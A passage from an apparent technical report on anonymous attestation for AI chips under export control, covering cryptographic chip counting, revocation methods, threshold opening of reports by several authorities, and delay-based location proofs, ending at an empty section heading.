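For example, let g = 2, h = 3 and P = 23. One site has 3 chips and picks r = 2, so its commitment is 2^3 · 3^2 = 72, which is 3 modulo 23. Another has 4 chips and picks r = 1, so its commitment is 2^4 · 3 = 48, which is 2. The product of the commitments is 6. This is also the commitment to 7 chips with r = 3, because 2^7 · 3^3 is 3,456, which is 6 modulo 23.

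The operator could open the product to reveal a total of 7 without revealing how many chips are at each site. It could also keep the total secret and prove only that it does not exceed a limit, L:

1. The regulator multiplies the sites' commitments to get C, a commitment to the total.
2. It computes g^L / C, which is a commitment to L minus the total.
3. The operator commits to each binary digit of this difference and proves that every digit is 0 or 1.
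4. It proves that the digits add up to the difference.

If the limit is 10,000 chips and the operator is within it, the limit minus the operator's total fits in 14 binary digits. If the operator had 10,300 chips, the difference would be −300. In modular arithmetic with realistic parameters, this is the same as an enormous positive number, which doesn't fit in 14 digits. Each site must also prove that its own number isn't negative, or one site could commit to −500 and bring the total back under the limit.

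Camenisch lists proofs that a hidden number lies in a given range among the building blocks of DAA, but some are too imprecise for counting chips. With the parameters that Ge and Tate suggest, their proof for a 14-bit number would only convince a verifier that the number was within about 2^197 of the expected value. That can be adequate for checking the size of a cryptographic secret, but checking a limit of 10,000 chips requires an exact proof.

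The operator should also be careful about which exact totals it reveals. If it reveals the total for ten sites and later the total for nine of them, the regulator can work out the number at the tenth. Proving only that the total is below a fixed limit reveals much less.

None of this shows that the hidden numbers are true, so a site with 3,000 chips could commit to 2,000. When the hidden number is a total of operations, the chips could make the commitments themselves. Each chip would commit to its own count, sign the commitment with DAA and give r to the host. The regulator would discard duplicates, multiply the remaining commitments and check the operator's proof about the product. Because the regulator does the multiplication, the operator couldn't omit a report from the total after submitting it. However, the chips would need protected counters, which current GPUs lack.

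An operator could still keep its count below a limit by preventing some chips from reporting. This only requires disconnecting a cable, whereas inflating the count requires extra certified secrets. A count is therefore better evidence of the minimum number of chips an operator has than of the maximum.

### What 9,700 reports out of 10,000 prove

Suppose an export licence covers 10,000 chips, and the regulator receives valid reports with 9,700 different pseudonyms under one quarterly basename. This proves that the reports were signed with 9,700 different certified secrets. If the issuer gave each chip only one certificate, and nobody has extracted a secret, then 9,700 genuine chips reported. The certificates would also have to include the licence number, because otherwise the operator could replace missing chips with chips from another licence.

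The regulator cannot tell which 300 chips were silent. Even if it has all 10,000 serial numbers from the export documents, it cannot cross any off, because it cannot match the pseudonyms to serial numbers. Without other information, each chip has a 3 per cent chance of being one of the 300. A broken chip, one still in its box and one smuggled abroad all look the same, and the regulator would need other evidence to trace them.

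Three hundred chips would also be hard to find from outside. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. At the same rate, 300 H100s would draw about 0.3 megawatts.

The count also doesn't show whether the operator has uncertified chips. Smuggled chips that were never enrolled in the scheme have no valid signature to send, nor do chips from manufacturers that don't take part. Koopmanschap and Barten treat finding hidden computing capacity as a separate problem from monitoring known facilities, and consider it the harder one as the amount of computing that matters shrinks. They cite work by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which traced 15.7 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's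 search for large data centres identified facilities housing only 15 per cent of the chips, and an anonymous count would not help to find the rest.

The opposite problem arises if the issuer certifies secrets that no chip holds. Software could use those secrets to sign reports indistinguishable from those of real chips. If 300 chips had disappeared and the operator had 300 false certificates, the regulator would still count the full 10,000. The cryptography cannot prevent this. Kalos and Bernstein assume an honest issuer when they consider fake identities, and Catarineu and colleagues only try to make such identities expensive to create.

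A regulator could compare the number of certificates with the number of chips manufactured. The issuer could report how many devices it has certified without learning anyone's pseudonyms. An independent production count is feasible because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use.

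Inspectors could also count the chips in person. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes them doing this at data centres and setting up cameras to ensure that no chips leave. Governments could start immediately, but operators would have to reveal their sites and let inspectors in.

Checking a sample would disclose less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes verifying the locations and owners of randomly chosen chips from manufacture until destruction, but says this would probably be difficult for chips that already exist. The regulator could pick 100 of the 10,000 serial numbers at random and ask the operator to produce those chips, while the other 9,900 remained anonymous. If false certificates had hidden 300 missing chips, the sample would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time.

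## Revoking chips that are anonymous

Revoking a GPU is easy with today's attestation. NVIDIA marks the chip's certificate as revoked, and a verifier that checks the certificate's status then rejects the chip. An anonymous signature hides the certificate, so the verifier cannot check its status. A presentation from NIST, the US standards agency, describes revocation as "inherently in tension with Anonymity" because it requires some connection between signatures.

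A regulator might want to revoke a chip because someone has extracted its secret, f, and can sign as the chip using ordinary software. It might also want to revoke a diverted chip, which is intact and signs truthfully but is held by someone who shouldn't have it. Designers of anonymous attestation have mostly worried about extracted secrets. In *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, Brickell and Li argue that a device need not be revoked if it is stolen or changes owner, because it is still a valid device. An export enforcer would want to revoke a diverted chip even though it is still valid in this sense.

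### When the secret has leaked

If someone publishes a chip's secret f, a revocation manager can put it on a public list. As in the original DAA scheme, the verifier rejects any report whose pseudonym matches a listed secret, and the chips do no extra work.

The verifier has much less work to do if the chips share a basename. *Fast Revocation of Attribute-Based Credentials for Both Users and Verifiers* (Lueks, Alpár and colleagues) reports computing about 50,000 pseudonyms per second on one processor core with a fast elliptic curve, and about 7,500 with older modular arithmetic. At the faster speed, checking 10,000 reports against 1,000 leaked secrets would take 200 seconds if every report had its own random base. If all the chips used the same quarterly basename, the verifier could compute the 1,000 pseudonyms once, in 0.02 seconds, and then look up each report's pseudonym in that list.

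Putting a chip's secret f on the revocation list also ends the chip's past anonymity, because anyone who kept old reports can use f to check which ones came from that chip. Brickell and Li intended this as a penalty for revoked devices. For AI chips, the penalty could fall on an operator whose chip someone else stole and opened.

### When the only evidence is a signature

An attacker who extracts a secret f might not publish it. Brickell and Li give the example of someone who uses an extracted secret to obtain a key for protected films and then puts the film key into copying software. Investigators who find the software can trace the film key back to the signature that obtained it, but they don't know f.

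EPID (Enhanced Privacy ID), the variant of DAA that Intel used in its chips and has since retired, can revoke a device from such a signature. Each EPID signature contains a random base B and a pseudonym K = B^f. Revocation works like this:

1. The revocation manager verifies the suspicious signature and copies its base and pseudonym, B₁ and K₁, onto a public list.
2. The verifier sends the latest list to each chip that wants to attest.
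3. For each entry, the chip picks a random number β and computes D = (B₁^f / K₁)^β.
4. The chip signs its report, sends the values of D, and proves in zero knowledge that it used the same f throughout.
5. The verifier rejects the report if any D is 1.

Suppose the list contains a signature with base 2 and pseudonym 9, with all arithmetic modulo 23. The chip that made this signature has f = 5, because 2^5 is 32, which is 9, so it gets D = 1 whatever β it picks. A chip with f = 7 computes 2^7 = 128, which is 13, and divides by 9 to get 4. If it picks β = 3, it sends 4^3 = 64, which is 18, and passes. Without β, it would send 4 every time it received this list, and the verifier could link its reports.

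For each entry on the list, the chip computes two or three exponentiations and the verifier computes one or two. At the speed that Lueks and colleagues measured, a list of 1,000 signatures would add at most 0.06 seconds on an ordinary processor core. The operations that use f have to happen in the GPU's root of trust, which would probably be much slower.

Every chip in the group has to do this extra work, so the issuer tries to keep the list short. According to Intel's documentation, the issuer leaves out signatures made with a secret already on the list of leaked secrets, and removes signatures once the secret behind them becomes known. Several entries may still belong to one device, because nobody can link them.

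Post-quantum versions have larger signatures. *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* estimates about 170 kilobytes per signature for a revocation list of 10 entries and 5.3 megabytes for 1,000, though nobody has implemented the scheme. An earlier scheme based on hash functions needs 11.8 megabytes and almost 90 seconds for 1,000 entries. A data-centre host could handle either scheme for a daily report.

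A regulator could use a signature list to revoke a diverted chip if it could tell that a report came from such a chip. For example, a report might arrive from a network address in a country that the licence excludes. The regulator could add that report's signature to the list, and the chip's later attestations would fail without anyone learning its serial number.

A regulator could also misuse the list to trace an honest chip. It could add one of Monday's reports to the list and see which chip fails on Tuesday. Brickell and Li reply that the owner can see the list, and so will know that somebody has revoked or is tracing the device. The owner could then refuse to sign, but refusing would also single out the chip.

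Signature lists also require the chip to compute with bases from old signatures. This brings back the TPM 2.0 flaw that let someone who took over a host recognise its old signatures. Camenisch and colleagues could protect old signatures against this only by giving up signature-based revocation.

If the chips share a basename, the regulator can block a pseudonym with a simple lookup, but the block ends when the basename changes. To keep blocking the chip after that, the regulator would have to put the old pseudonym on a signature list.

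### When the only evidence is a serial number

DAA alone cannot revoke a diverted chip whose secret has not leaked. Suppose customs officers find a smuggler's invoice with a GPU's serial number on it. The issuer can confirm that this GPU joined the scheme, but it never saw the GPU's secret, so it cannot compute the pseudonym to reject. The regulator may have hundreds of the GPU's signatures in its archive, but it doesn't know which ones to list. Cancelling the certificate in the issuer's records has no effect, because the verifier never sees the certificate or contacts the issuer.

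Lueks and colleagues propose adding a second hidden number, a revocation value, to each certificate. The holder makes a pseudonym from this value and the current period, and the verifier checks whether it is on the list of revoked pseudonyms for that period. Revoking a chip then requires its revocation value but not f, so somebody has to keep a copy of that value.

The chip's owner could keep the value needed to revoke it. Lueks and colleagues suggest that the owner of a smart card print this value when the card is issued and hand it over if the card is stolen. A chip's owner can protect the chip's past reports by handing over only the pseudonyms for future periods. For a chip that reports quarterly and has five years left on its certificate, that is 20 pseudonyms. This would suit an owner whose chip was stolen, but an owner that sold the chip to a smuggler would have no reason to cooperate.

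The other option is an escrow agent that keeps the revocation value of every chip and releases one when it receives sufficient evidence. The agent could also use these values to track every honest chip, just as a manufacturer could if it kept a list of the chips' secrets.

### Certificates that expire

A regulator can avoid keeping any tracing values if the chips' certificates last only a short time. With quarterly certificates, renewal would have these steps:

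1. The chip identifies itself to the issuer with its device key.
2. The issuer checks the serial number against a list of chips that are no longer in good standing.
3. If the chip is not on the list, the issuer certifies its f together with the name of the next quarter.
4. When the chip signs a report, it reveals the quarter and hides the rest of the certificate.
5. The verifier rejects certificates from earlier quarters.

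Once a diverted chip's serial number is on the list, the chip can pass attestation only until its current certificate expires. The verifier doesn't have to check a revocation list, and the chip's reports stay anonymous because the issuer never learns its pseudonyms.

In exchange, every chip must identify itself to the issuer once a quarter to renew its certificate. In the earlier example, where 300 of 10,000 chips are silent, the issuer could name any that had failed to renew. An export enforcer would find that list very useful, and a host state might object to it for the same reason. The list would miss a diverted chip that kept renewing, because a chip can contact the issuer over the internet from anywhere. The issuer can refuse that chip a certificate only after someone discovers the diversion.

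The issuer may not need to contact each chip after it joins. *Solving Revocation with Efficient Update of Anonymous Credentials* (Camenisch, Kohlweiss and Soriente, 2010) describes a scheme in which the device and issuer interact only once, when the device joins. The issuer then computes and publishes a small update for each valid certificate, and each device combines its own update with its old certificate. If an update took 100 bytes, the file for a million chips would be 100 megabytes, and every host could download the whole file to avoid revealing which chips it has. The issuer would then no longer know which chips were still active.

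Camenisch, Kohlweiss and Soriente say the method does not suit periods as short as an hour, because the issuer has to prepare an update for every valid certificate. *Remote Credential Management with Mutual Attestation for Trusted Execution Environments* (2018) describes a variant for TPM 2.0 in which the issuer regularly changes its own public key and lets only devices in good standing update their certificates.

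### Accumulators

An accumulator compresses a set of numbers into one public value. It lets a chip prove that it is still in the set of valid chips, or that it is not in the set of revoked ones, without revealing which chip it is.

In one common design, the issuer gives each chip a different prime number. With three chips and the primes 3, 5 and 7, the issuer publishes:

V = g^(3 · 5 · 7) = g^105 mod n

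Only the issuer knows the prime factors of n. The chip with the prime 3 also receives a witness, W = g^35. Since W^3 equals V, the witness shows that 3 is in the set. When attesting, the chip proves in zero knowledge that it has a prime and a witness that gives V when raised to that prime, and that its certificate contains the same prime.

To revoke the chip with the prime 7, the issuer publishes the new value V′ = g^15. The chip with the prime 3 now needs the witness g^5. Its host can calculate this from public information, because W / V′^2 is g^(35 − 30). The revoked chip cannot do this calculation and has no other practical way to find a witness for V′.

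The issuer assigned the primes, so it can revoke a diverted chip by its serial number. It doesn't need to know f or see any chip again, and the revocation takes effect as soon as verifiers switch to the new value. In principle, the issuer could use the prime e in the original DAA certificate as the number it accumulates. The host already stores e, so it could do the extra work without the chip.

Hosts have to keep their witnesses up to date. Belgium's electronic identity system had about 375,000 revocations a year, and its cards might go unused for long periods. Camenisch, Kohlweiss and Soriente cite an estimate that an update in that system would take 10 minutes. They suggest combining one-day certificates with an accumulator for urgent revocations, so that each card would process only about 1,000 updates. A data-centre host is always online and could process each revocation as it happened.

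A tree of hashes can do the same job. *ShadowPath* (Herbke, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) assigns each credential a place in the tree. The place stays empty unless the issuer revokes the credential. The issuer publishes the tree and its root, a single hash that depends on every entry. The holder downloads the tree and proves in zero knowledge that its credential's place is consistent with the root and is empty.

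On a desktop computer, making this proof took a median of 372 milliseconds and checking it took 3.7 milliseconds. The proof's size and the work of checking it don't grow with the number of revoked credentials. The holder's privacy depends on the issuer and verifier not sharing information, because a verifier that learns a credential's hidden identifier can test it against a public value in the proof. This dependence comes from how ShadowPath links its proofs, so other accumulators may not have it.

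### How the mechanisms compare

| Mechanism | What the revoker must know | Cost per attestation as the list grows | Past signatures become linkable | Who learns the serial number at renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of leaked secrets | The chip's f | One exponentiation per entry for the verifier, or one lookup with a shared basename | Yes, for anyone | No renewal |
| EPID signature list | One of the chip's signatures | Two or three exponentiations per entry for the chip, one or two for the verifier | No | No renewal |
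| Escrowed revocation values | The serial number, with the agent's help | One lookup | Only for the agent, even before revocation | No renewal |
| Short-lived certificates | The serial number | No increase | No | The issuer, unless it publishes updates |
| Accumulator or hash tree | The number or place assigned to the chip | No increase, but hosts must process updates | No | Nobody, if hosts download public updates |

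For export enforcement, short-lived certificates are probably the best starting point. They let a regulator revoke a chip by its serial number, which is what an investigator is most likely to have, and they add the least cryptography to DAA. An accumulator would be worth adding if waiting for a certificate to expire took too long. A regulator should keep a list of leaked secrets in either case, because it adds little overhead.

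The mechanisms that work from serial numbers can also be used to identify an honest chip. If the issuer revoked one chip in the middle of a quarter, the regulator could see which pseudonym stopped appearing and learn which of that quarter's reports came from that chip. Revoking chips only when the basename changes would prevent this, because all the pseudonyms change at the same time. Urgent revocations would lose this protection because they could not wait for the basename to change.

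### One secret that poses as many chips

Researchers have extracted attestation keys from deployed processors, so a regulator should expect that keys will eventually be extracted from some AI chips too. This is more serious when signatures are fully anonymous, because an attacker can then use one key to imitate any number of chips, rather than only the chip it came from. An operator that had diverted 300 chips could forge all their reports with one extracted key.

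Pseudonyms limit the damage. If a quarterly census uses one basename for all operators, each secret counts as one chip, so the operator would need 300 extracted secrets to hide 300 missing chips.

Even with a shared basename, an operator could extract a chip's secret, sell the chip abroad and use software to keep sending its reports. The regulator would still see one pseudonym per quarter. It could not add the secret to a revocation list, because only the operator would have it. If the chip also attested under the same basename, the repeated pseudonym would expose the copy, but a smuggler could keep the chip from attesting.

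An attacker who had the chip's device key as well could rejoin after revocation with a new f. The issuer would have to block the device key too, which means finding out which chip it belongs to. If a flaw exposed the secrets of a whole chip model, the issuer could revoke the group by withdrawing the group's public key. Every honest chip in the group would then have to rejoin, preferably after an update that fixed the flaw.

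### What a revoked chip loses

Revocation makes a chip's attestations fail, but the chip can still compute. Revocation worked in Brickell and Li's example because a device had to pass attestation to receive the keys for protected films. Similarly, a revoked GPU would be worth less to a smuggler who wanted to rent it to cloud customers that check attestations. An operator might also need passing reports to keep its export licence or buy more chips. But a company that trains its own models on smuggled GPUs in its own building doesn't need to pass attestation, so revoking those GPUs wouldn't affect it.

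## Letting several authorities together identify a chip

A signature list lets a regulator block the chip behind a suspicious report without revealing which chip it is. An investigator would usually want the serial number, because it leads to the shipping records and the buyer. Group signatures can provide it to whoever holds an opening key. *Traceable Signatures* (Kiayias, Tsiounis and Yung) credits Chaum and van Heyst with introducing these signatures in 1991. DAA omits the opening key so that nobody can misuse it. Threshold opening is a compromise that divides the key among several authorities so that none can identify a chip alone.

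### Encrypting the chip's identity

Suppose that when a chip joins, the issuer records g^f next to its serial number. The issuer cannot practically compute f from this value, or match it with the chip's pseudonyms, which have other bases. The authorities choose a secret opening key y and publish Y = g^y. For each report, the chip's host picks a random r and attaches two values:

R = g^r

S = g^f · Y^r

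Anyone who has y can compute R^y, which equals Y^r, and divide S by it to get g^f. The issuer then looks up the serial number. Because r is new each time, the encrypted identity looks different in every report.

A dishonest operator might encrypt another chip's identity or a meaningless number. To prevent this, the report includes a zero-knowledge proof that the same f appears in S, in the pseudonym and in the certificate. The regulator can check this proof without decrypting anything, and rejects the report if the proof fails.

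*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) presents such a scheme for federated learning, in which participants train a shared model without pooling their data. In the paper's tests on one ordinary processor, creating a submission took about 2.1 milliseconds and checking it took 3.0. A GPU's root of trust would probably be slower, but the extra work would hardly matter for a daily report.

### Dividing the key

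If any three of five authorities should be able to decrypt together, each needs a share of y. The shares can be five points on a curve of the form y + aj + bj², where j is the authority's number. Any three points determine the curve and so reveal y, while any two are consistent with every possible y.

Take g = 2 and work modulo 23. Since 2^11 reduces to 1, we reduce exponents modulo 11. Let y = 7 and let the curve be 7 + j + j². The five shares are 9, 2, 8, 5 and 4, and Y is 2^7 = 128, which reduces to 13. A chip with f = 5 has g^f = 9. If it picks r = 3, it sends R = 8 and S = 9 · 13^3, which reduces to 16.

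To open the report, the first three authorities each raise R to the power of their share:

1. The first computes 8^9, which is 9.
2. The second computes 8^2, which is 18.
3. The third computes 8^8, which is 4.

On any curve of this form, y equals three times the first share, minus three times the second, plus the third. In the exponents, this becomes 9^3 · 4 / 18^3, which is 12 modulo 23. Dividing S by 12 gives 9, so the report came from the chip with g^f = 9. The authorities never reveal their shares or reassemble y, so opening one report doesn't enable anyone to open the next.

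In the scheme by Mishra and colleagues, each authority also proves that it used its correct share, so it cannot send a false value that would identify the wrong chip. The authorities generate the shares jointly, because anyone who dealt them out could keep a copy of y.

In *Short Threshold Dynamic Group Signatures*, Camenisch, Drijvers and colleagues (2020) divide the issuer's power as well as the opener's, since having only one of either creates a single point of failure. For AI chips, this could prevent a manufacturer from certifying false chips on its own. Each signature contains only two group elements and three exponents, about 200 bytes on a common curve.

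Opening a report is also fast. Mishra and colleagues needed less than 4.3 milliseconds, not counting communication, even when five of nine authorities had to take part. The computation is too quick to deter authorities from opening reports, so any restraint has to come from the authorities and their rules.

### Three of five authorities

Suppose the exporting state, the host state, the manufacturer, an operators' association and an international body each hold one share. Suppose also that someone seeking a wrongful opening has a 0.1 chance of getting each authority to take part, whether by deception, hacking or pressure. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least three take part is:

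10 · 0.1³ · 0.9² + 5 · 0.1⁴ · 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

So about 0.9 per cent of wrongful attempts succeed. If each authority refuses a rightful request with probability 0.3, the request fails when at least three refuse:

10 · 0.3³ · 0.7² + 5 · 0.3⁴ · 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

These probabilities are only illustrative, but they show how the choice of threshold trades one kind of error against the other.

| Authorities needed, out of five | Wrongful attempts that succeed | Rightful requests that fail |
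|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 8% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 83% |

With a threshold of three, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 58 per cent chance of at least one wrongful opening. The authorities should therefore record failed requests as well as successful ones.

The authorities are unlikely to be independent. A manufacturer must obey the courts of the country where it is based, which may be the exporting state. If those two authorities always act together, 2.8 per cent of wrongful attempts succeed. If the operators' association also answers to that government, the government can supply the three shares needed with a single decision, and 10 per cent of wrongful attempts succeed. Dividing the key then protects chips no better than giving it to one authority. The proportion of rightful requests that fail also rises,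 to 30 per cent.

If the operators are local companies, their association might follow the host state instead. Either way, the number of governments that must agree matters more than the number of authorities.

### Finding one suspect's reports

Opening a report reveals the chip's serial number, but an investigator with a smuggler's invoice already has the serial number and needs to find that chip's reports. With only an opening key, the authorities would have to open every report to find them, which would also identify all the chips that aren't under suspicion. Kiayias and his co-authors designed traceable signatures to avoid this.

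Each member of the group has a tag, x, which the group manager also knows. For each signature, the member picks a random k and includes two values:

B = g^k

T = B^x

The signature also contains a proof that the tag matches the member's certificate. To trace a suspected member, the manager releases that member's tag, and searchers test each signature to see whether B^x equals T.

Suppose the suspect chip's tag is 4, again with g = 2 and arithmetic modulo 23. If the chip picks k = 3, its signature contains B = 2^3 = 8 and T = 8^4 = 2. A searcher with the tag also computes 8^4 and finds that it matches T. Another chip, with tag 6 and k = 5, sends B = 2^5 = 9 and T = 9^6 = 3. The searcher computes 9^4 = 6, which doesn't match T, and learns only that this signature isn't the suspect's.

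If 10,000 chips report daily, they send about 900,000 reports in a quarter. Testing all of these against one tag would take about 18 seconds on one processor core, at the speed Lueks and colleagues measured for pseudonyms. Opening them all would take 30 to 60 minutes at the speeds reported for VeilFL, and would identify every chip that had reported.

Each member also has a second secret that the manager doesn't know, so a searcher with the tag cannot sign as the chip. The member can use this secret to prove that it made a particular signature. An operator could therefore voluntarily identify its chip as the source of a report that had alarmed the regulator, without the proof exposing the chip's other reports.

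In the original scheme, the manager holds every tag and could secretly trace anyone. Kiayias and colleagues note that the manager's role may be split among several parties. For AI chips, the five authorities could each hold a share of every tag and reassemble only the suspected chip's tag. Even then, a released tag exposes all the reports the chip signs with it, including those from before the suspected diversion. Giving each chip a new tag every year would limit this exposure.

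If a chip has a quarterly pseudonym, opening one report to identify the chip also identifies it as the source of all its other reports under the same basename.

### Linking incidents before naming a chip

A suspicious report may have an innocent explanation, such as a badly configured network that makes a chip appear to be abroad. Mishra and colleagues therefore separate linking from identification, using two committees:

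1. When a public log confirms a fault, the first committee decrypts g^f.
2. The log counts the faults that have the same g^f.
3. Once the count reaches an agreed number, the second committee raises g^f to its own secret key, z.
4. The issuer looks up the result, g^(fz), in its directory.

The directory doesn't contain g^f, so the first committee's result doesn't identify the participant. When it joined, the participant computed g^(fz) by raising the second committee's public key, g^z, to the power f. For AI chips, a regulator could learn that three suspicious reports came from the same chip before anyone could learn its serial number.

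The faults in this scheme are duplicate submissions and submissions that two separate servers have both rejected, and software can confirm either kind. Similarly, *Lacan* (Takada, Yoshinaka and colleagues, 2026) lets a trusted verifier identify the sender of an anonymous message only if the message breaks a published rule that a computer can evaluate.

A regulator could write such a rule for repeated pseudonyms in a census. Evidence of diversion is usually harder to judge, since an operator can relay its network traffic through another country and an informant can lie. The authorities would have to decide whether the evidence justified identifying the chip, and they might reasonably disagree.

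### Theft, legal compulsion and secret openings

Keeping an opening key is a form of key escrow, which means storing a key so that someone can later recover protected information. Thieves would want the opening key because it could identify the chip behind every report in a regulator's archive. A thief would need three shares, and the authorities could keep them offline because openings should be rare. The authorities could regularly replace the shares without changing the key, so that shares stolen in different years would not work together. They could also use a new key each year and destroy old ones once investigators no longer needed them. These precautions would not stop someone with a large quantum computer, who could compute y from the published Y without any shares.

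Legal compulsion is a more serious threat, because a government can order authorities under its control to use their shares, however well protected. Placing the authorities in different jurisdictions would help but would also slow legitimate investigations. Takada and colleagues observe that disclosure across borders requires case-by-case decisions. Someone could move a chip again while the authorities argued over a request.

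Any three authorities could also open a report secretly, because they need only the two encrypted values and their shares, and the calculation leaves no trace in the report. Li, Galindo and Wang (2019) argue in *Auditable Credential Anonymity Revocation Based on Privacy-Preserving Smart Contracts* that outsiders cannot adequately audit existing methods of revoking anonymity, and they propose using a public ledger. *VeilAudit* (2025), a scheme for blockchains, records which committee members approved an identification and when.

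If a log listed the reports that the authorities had opened, operators could compare it with copies of their own reports to see which had been opened. A smuggler could do the same and learn about an investigation. To delay this, the authorities could first publish only a commitment to the report they were opening, and reveal the report itself some months later.

The authorities can bypass the log. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the cryptography doesn't enforce their rule about the number of faults, and their security claims don't cover a committee with a corrupt majority. They describe PAPR, an earlier system that hides the committee's membership from the authority, so the authority has to post a public request to reach the committee. This would not work with five named institutions, because they could contact one another directly. It would need a large pool of key holders from which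 the system secretly chose a committee.

Dishonest authorities might also create false signatures. *Foundations of Dynamic Group Signatures* (Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig, 2025) constructs a scheme that meets the standard security definitions but lets a malicious opener produce valid signatures that belong to no enrolled member. In a similar scheme for AI chips, dishonest authorities could fake reports from chips that don't exist. The paper defines additional properties that rule this out and gives a scheme that has them. A regulator should require these properties as well as the standard ones.

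### A veto for the host state

A host state might accept a system for identifying chips only if it could block any request. The authorities could arrange this by giving the host state a separate key that every decryption needs. They could also require two of the other four authorities to take part.

If the authorities were independent, this veto would reduce the share of wrongful attempts that succeed from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent, but raise the share of rightful requests that fail from 16 to 36 per cent. The veto is more valuable to the host state if the exporting state controls the manufacturer and the operators' association, because it then reduces the share of wrongful attempts that succeed from 10 to 1 per cent.

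The same veto could protect someone who diverts chips. A host state that tolerates smuggling, or is itself the smugglers' customer, will refuse every request that threatens to expose the smuggling. Without a veto, the other four authorities could still open the report if three of them agreed. If they decided independently, that would happen about 65 per cent of the time.

If the host state had a veto, the exporting state could still treat repeated refusals as a reason to deny further licences, although this would also punish honest operators in the host state. Without a veto, the host state might refuse to join the scheme at all, so the exporting state may have to accept one to get any reports.

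### What opening can and cannot find

Opening can identify only a chip that has sent a report. If 300 of 10,000 chips send no report, the authorities have no signatures from them to decrypt, and releasing the missing chips' tags would let them find only old reports. Opening the other 9,700 reports would reveal the missing serial numbers by elimination, but it would also end the anonymity of every chip that complied.

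Opening is more useful when a diverter needs valid reports, for example to rent a GPU to customers who check the reports. It would also help after someone extracted a chip's secret and used it in software. Opening a report would identify the chip the secret came from, so the issuer could block that chip's device key and stop the attacker from joining again. It would not show who extracted the secret or where the software was running.

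### Proposals for AI chips

Nobody appears to have specified an authority that could identify an AI chip from an anonymous report. Several proposals would divide other powers over chips among multiple authorities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure with an extra processor that monitors the AI chip and can enforce rules on it. A quorum of states could set these rules, or large training runs could require several states' approval. A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), considers consensus, supermajorities and vetoes for updating the rules.

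*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that several parties jointly control whether a frontier training run can begin. Approving a run and identifying a chip could use similar threshold cryptography, but a run blocked by mistake can still start later, while mistakenly disclosing a chip's identity can't be undone.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) comes closer to describing the institutions that joint opening would need. It proposes regional authorities to conduct attestation and handle disputes, under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur. One of these authorities could hold the international body's share in the example above. That authority would still need rules on what evidence justifies an opening, how soon to tell the operator, and who can hear an appeal.

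## Proving a chip is in a permitted country without revealing its site

Revoking or identifying a chip requires evidence against it, and for an export enforcer the most useful evidence would show that the chip has left the country its licence names. Ordinary attestation doesn't provide this. Satellite navigation doesn't help much either, because its signals often don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. Most proposals instead time how long a chip takes to answer a message, which limits how far away it can be because no signal can travel faster than light.

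### From delay to distance

A delay-based check uses landmarks, which are trusted servers at known locations. One check works like this:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random challenge and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its device key and returns the result.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature.
4. The landmark calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

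Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows a distance of at most 100 km. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within about 400 km of it. That area includes all of Singapore, Kuala Lumpur and a large part of Sumatra, so the chip could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. Each additional landmark gives another such area, and the chip must be where all of them overlap.

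Time the chip spends signing enlarges the disc as much as time the signal spends on the cable. If signing takes 2 milliseconds, the radius grows by 200 km. Distance-bounding protocols avoid this by moving the signature out of the timed part. The chip commits to a secret random number in advance. When the challenge arrives, the chip combines it with that number in one very fast operation, then signs the whole exchange afterwards.

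### What a slow reply means

A fast reply proves that the chip is near. A slow reply leaves its distance uncertain, because the network may be congested or the operator may be delaying the reply. A chip in a forbidden country and a chip in the next building can both take 100 milliseconds to answer.

A delay measurement can therefore rule out one place only by showing that the chip is close to another. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that responds to a landmark server in Singapore within 13 milliseconds cannot be on the mainland, even if its signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum.

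O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators treat a chip as if it were in a restricted location when its replies are too slow to rule that out. Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, likewise notes that an unusually wide range of possible locations could be a warning sign. This approach would also flag honest operators with poor connections, though they could repeat the check and rely on their fastest reply. A data centre kept offline for security couldn't reply at all.

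### Choosing a safe speed

Radio and laser links through the air carry signals faster than fibre does, at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. An operator with such a link could be nearly 600 km from the landmark and answer in 4 milliseconds. A regulator that expects determined cheating should allow 150 km per millisecond of round trip, or state that it assumes ordinary fibre.

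Some location methods assume a lower speed than fibre allows, because internet traffic often takes indirect routes. They estimate the likely distance instead of the greatest possible one, and this estimate is usually more accurate but easier to fool. Suppose replies to a landmark from 400 km away usually take 8 milliseconds. An operator that rented dark fibre, an unused cable, along a direct route could reply in 8 milliseconds from 800 km away.

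The calculation also assumes that only the chip can sign. Girish, Gluch and colleagues (2026) state in *Private Proofs of When and Where* that cheaters who work together can always defeat a position check that uses ordinary, non-quantum messages, unless the check makes further assumptions such as trusted hardware. For example, someone who extracted a chip's device key could put a copy near each landmark and delay each copy's reply so that it takes as long as a reply from the claimed site. Anyone who took over a landmark could invent its timings, but O'Gara and colleagues describe a protocol that tolerates a certain proportion of compromised landmarks.

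### NVIDIA's feature and the published tests

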